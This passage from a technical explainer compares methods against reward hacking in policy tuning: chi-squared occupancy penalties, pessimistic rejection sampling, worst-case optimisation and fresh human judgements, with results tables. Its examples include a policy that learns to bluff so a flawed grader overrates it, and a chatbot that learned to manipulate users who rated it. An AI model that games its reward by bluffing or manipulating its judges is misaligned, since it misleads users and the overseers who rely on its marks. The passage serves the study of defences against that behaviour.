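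The penalty on occupancy prevented reward hacking in every test and did better than the usual penalty on actions. Most of the benefit seems to come from penalising occupancy rather than actions, because a KL penalty on occupancy did nearly as well in the blood glucose test (−48.9). In the epidemic test, a KL penalty on the occupancy of situations alone did best (−10.24). On the language model, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between runs with KL.

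These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. A designer who can't observe the true reward can't choose it that way, so the table shows what the method can achieve when tuned well.

The table also shows that staying close to the reference policy can limit improvement in the true reward. In traffic and blood glucose, the penalised policies achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the epidemic they achieved 11%.

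### Pessimism at the moment of answering

A company can also apply a chi-squared penalty without retraining the writer. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that, like best-of-N, only selects among the reference policy's answers. A parameter β sets the strength of the penalty, and the algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw N answers from the reference policy and mark them with the grader.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(mark − λ, 0) over these answers equals β.
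3. Draw further answers one at a time. Reject any with a mark below λ, and accept any other with probability (mark − λ) / (R − λ), where R is the highest possible mark.
4. Return the first accepted answer. After N rejections, return one more draw whatever its mark.

For the writer with β = 1 and a large N, the threshold is 6.39. The algorithm rejects every plainly wrong answer, accepts 45% of the correct ones and accepts every bluff. Because the writer rarely bluffs to begin with, bluffs make up only 3.6% of the accepted answers, and the true return is 7.71. The third step takes 3.6 draws on average. A larger N only makes the threshold more accurate, whereas with best-of-N it eventually makes the writer bluff every time.

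The accepted answers follow the policy that maximises the average mark minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence. Under this policy, an answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its mark exceeds the threshold, rather than exponentially with the mark. For small changes to a policy, β/2 times the chi-squared divergence nearly equals β times the KL divergence, so it is fair to compare the two at the same β. The table gives the writer's true return.

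| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.07 | 7.65 |
| 2 | 7.48 | 7.79 |
| 1 | 7.12 | 7.71 |
| 0.5 | 4.19 | 7.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 6.30 |

A badly chosen β does much less harm under the chi-squared penalty, but if β is 0.02 or less, the writer always bluffs under this penalty too.

The regret bound for this policy follows from the earlier one with one extra step. As before, the grader's average error is at most sqrt(C*) × ε on the comparison policy and sqrt(Ĉ) × ε on the chosen one, where C* and Ĉ are their coverage coefficients. Since the chosen policy maximises the penalised objective, its average mark can fall short of the comparison policy's by at most (β/2) × (C* − Ĉ). Hence

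regret ≤ sqrt(C*) × ε + (β/2) × C* + [ sqrt(Ĉ) × ε − (β/2) × Ĉ ].

The expression in square brackets is never more than ε²/(2β), however large Ĉ is, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the possible error. The chosen policy's coverage, which a designer can't easily control, therefore drops out of the bound. Setting β to ε / sqrt(C*) gives

regret ≤ 2 × sqrt(C*) × ε.

With C* = 16 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.08. When the writer is compared with a policy that always answers correctly, the bound is 2.58 and the actual regret is 0.33. Estimating the threshold from a sample adds a constant factor. Huang and colleagues' lower bound has the same form, so no algorithm with the same information can have a much better general guarantee.

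The computation is feasible. For rewards between 0 and 1, it takes roughly 1/β draws, apart from a logarithmic factor, so hundreds or thousands for the figures above. Sampling from the KL-penalised policy in the same way can take exponentially many draws in 1/β.

Huang and colleagues compared their pessimistic algorithm with best-of-N at 8,192 draws, using the language model Phi-3-Mini, three sets of questions and four reward models. With the weakest reward model, on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the untuned model, while the pessimistic algorithm changed it by +0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model on the same problems, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1%, slightly more than the pessimistic algorithm's 12.4%. The pessimistic algorithm had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of question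 set and reward model, and was never more than one percentage point behind.

These results modestly support the method. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers used the best β for their own algorithm but a fixed N for best-of-N. A well-chosen smaller N might have closed much of the gap. They also point out that these tests suit best-of-N, because when answers are either right or wrong, the best policy doesn't need to make any answer much more likely than it was before. Grading whole proofs instead of final answers could produce a larger difference.

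### Optimising against the worst true reward

The bound from correlation holds for every true reward that has the stated correlation with the proxy, but it is not the tightest. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact minimum over these rewards and train a policy to maximise it.

In standard units, any true reward with correlation ρ can be written as

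Z = ρ × Ẑ + sqrt(1 − ρ²) × U,

where U is a pattern of rewards that has an average of zero, a variance of 1 and no correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. The designer knows nothing else about U. The tuned policy's true gain is ρ × Ĝ plus sqrt(1 − ρ²) times its gain on U. The total change in the policy has a size of sqrt(χ²), and the proxy gain accounts for Ĝ of it. By the same logic as Pythagoras' theorem, at most sqrt(χ² − Ĝ²) is left over to lower U. The worst possible true gain is therefore

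ρ × Ĝ − sqrt(1 − ρ²) × sqrt(χ² − Ĝ²).

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.5, the new bound is 0.41 at a divergence of 4, compared with 0.375 for the earlier bound. At a divergence of 16, it is −1.02, compared with −1.125. Both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, Ĝ² / (1 − ρ²), which is 6.25 here, so the new objective doesn't certify any policy that the old one rejects. But it measures the guaranteed gain more accurately, so it can rank two policies differently.

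Liu and colleagues tested the method in the same simulations. The results from three of them and from the language model follow, with the unpenalised scale of each true reward.

| Test | Reference policy | Laidlaw and colleagues' method | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Epidemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
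| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The worst-case method gained about a quarter less true reward than the competing method on the traffic task and about a third less on the language-model task. On the epidemic task it gained more, and the competing method's true return fell below that of the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition.

The worst-case score, meaning the lowest true gain consistent with a given correlation, rose from about −19,600 standard deviations to −268 in traffic (correlation 0.3) and from −1.84 to −0.10 on the language model (correlation 0.4). The reference policy scores exactly zero on this measure, so a perfect optimiser of the worst case would score at least zero. The trained policies scored below zero, so although they were more robust than their rivals, the theorem did not guarantee that they were better than no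 tuning at all.

One cause may be the classifier that estimates the occupancy ratio. Liu and colleagues found that the original method updated it too few times for it to become accurate. About 0.04% of the traffic policy's occupancy was on situations and actions that the classifier labelled as never visited by the reference policy. Training the classifier for longer roughly halved this share, and the worst-case method reduced it to zero. In the epidemic and insulin simulations, the classifier found no such cases for any method, but it may simply have missed them.

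Another weakness is that designers don't know the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, so Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case score. That score depends on the assumed correlation, which they acknowledge makes it hard to say which worst case is meaningful. When the proxy gain is positive, underestimating the correlation is safer than overestimating it, because it only makes the guarantee more pessimistic.

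Knowledge about the true reward can make the method less cautious. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with unknown weights that can't be negative. This limits the worst case to plausible rewards. In traffic this version achieved −675, almost as good as the rival method, and its worst-case gain over rewards of this kind was 0.20 standard deviations. That gain fell to −0.12 when the worst case could also depend on journey time, which was part of the true reward but not of the proxy, so the guarantee depends on whether the list of features is complete.

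### New judgements on the policy's own answers

The methods so far guard against the proxy's errors but keep the proxy fixed. Engineers can also correct the proxy by asking people for more feedback. The worst-case weights can show which features a policy is exploiting, and Liu and colleagues suggest using them to decide where to ask for that feedback.

Once tuning is finished, the policy is fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the marks people give a random sample of its answers. With 1,000 marks on a ten-point scale, the average is, with 95% confidence, within 0.43 of the expected mark those people would give the policy's answers. Best-of-100 scores 2.93 by true reward and the untuned writer 5.58, so the company would need far fewer marks to learn that it should go back to the untuned writer.

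Engineers can improve the policy as well as check it by repeatedly tuning it a little, asking people to mark its latest answers, adding those marks to the existing data and refitting the grader. This is close to DAgger, except that people mark the policy's answers instead of supplying the right actions.

Optimisation then makes the proxy's errors easier to find, because the errors that the optimiser is currently exploiting are the ones people see most often. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bluff, staff would have to mark about 300 of the reference policy's answers, but only 3 from best-of-100. For the flawed answer that occurs once in 10,000 times, they would have to mark about 30,000 answers from the reference policy, but only 3 from best-of-10,000.

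The new marks measure the grader's error on the current policy's own answers, so the coverage coefficient in the regret bound is 1. But the guarantee covers only that policy. Refitting the grader changes the proxy, and the next round of tuning produces a new policy, which may give other answers that the grader overrates. If the grader overrates many different kinds of answer, each may take a round to correct. Smaller steps keep each new policy's coverage coefficient low relative to the latest data, but they require more rounds.

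The engineers also need to keep the old data. If the writer has stopped bluffing and they refit the grader only on the latest answers, the training data will contain no bluffs, and the new grader may overrate bluffs again. The writer may then go back to bluffing, much as a repeatedly retrained forecast can alternate between two values.

The main drawback is the time people need to judge the answers. Ten rounds of 1,000 answers, at two minutes per answer, take 333 hours. Checking long answers carefully would take far longer, and it becomes harder to do well as the model's work becomes harder to understand. How to use a limited number of judgements is partly an open question. Huang and colleagues list as future work the design of algorithms that explore efficiently when they can query the true reward or a reliable checker.

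Some errors are so rare that they are unlikely to appear in the samples. Suppose the writer can edit customer accounts, and one action in 100,000 permanently deletes a customer's records. A check of 1,000 actions has a 1% chance of including such a deletion, but a million actions in use would cause about ten. Judging those deletions correctly afterwards would not restore the records. People would have to approve risky actions in advance, or engineers would have to test the writer on copies of the accounts.

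Collecting new judgements also fails if the answers mislead the judges. Suppose a judge gives a bluff 10 if it convinces them and 0 if it doesn't. A bluff that convinces more than 80% of judges then gets a higher average mark than a correct answer. Perhaps only a few bluffs are that convincing at first, but tuning favours them, and judges keep giving them high marks in each new round. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' ratings, and it learned to manipulate users even though the ratings were fresh in every round.

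### What each method costs

Methods that keep a policy close to the reference policy also limit how often it can give good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Suppose the reference policy gives a brilliant answer once in 10,000 answers and the grader correctly marks it 10. The pessimistic algorithm treats this answer like a bluff, because both are rare and have high marks. With β = 1, the resulting policy would give it only about 3.6 times in 10,000. More generally, a policy's true gain in standard deviations is at most the square root of its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, even if the proxy is perfect.

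People can distinguish excellent answers from ones that only look excellent by making new judgements, but only if the policy produces such answers often enough for people to see them. A designer who wants more than small improvements has to accept some exposure to errors that nobody has yet checked.

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | True reward has a limited range | True return changes by at most the range × sqrt(KL/2), in either direction | Limits gains as much as losses |
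| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | A known correlation on the reference policy's behaviour, and accurate occupancy ratios | A lower bound on the true gain, which may be negative | Achieved only 11% of the available improvement in the epidemic test |
| Pessimism when answering | A good estimate of the grader's error and of the coverage of a good policy | Regret of at most about 2 × sqrt(C*) × ε | Many draws per question, and rare good answers stay rare |
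| Worst-case optimisation | The same as for the chi-squared penalty on occupancy | The exact minimum gain over all true rewards with that correlation | A quarter to a third less gain than the chi-squared penalty in two tests |
| New judgements each round | Judges whom the outputs don't mislead, and errors that are common enough to see and possible to undo | A direct estimate of the current policy's true return | People's time in every round, and no guarantee for the next policy |
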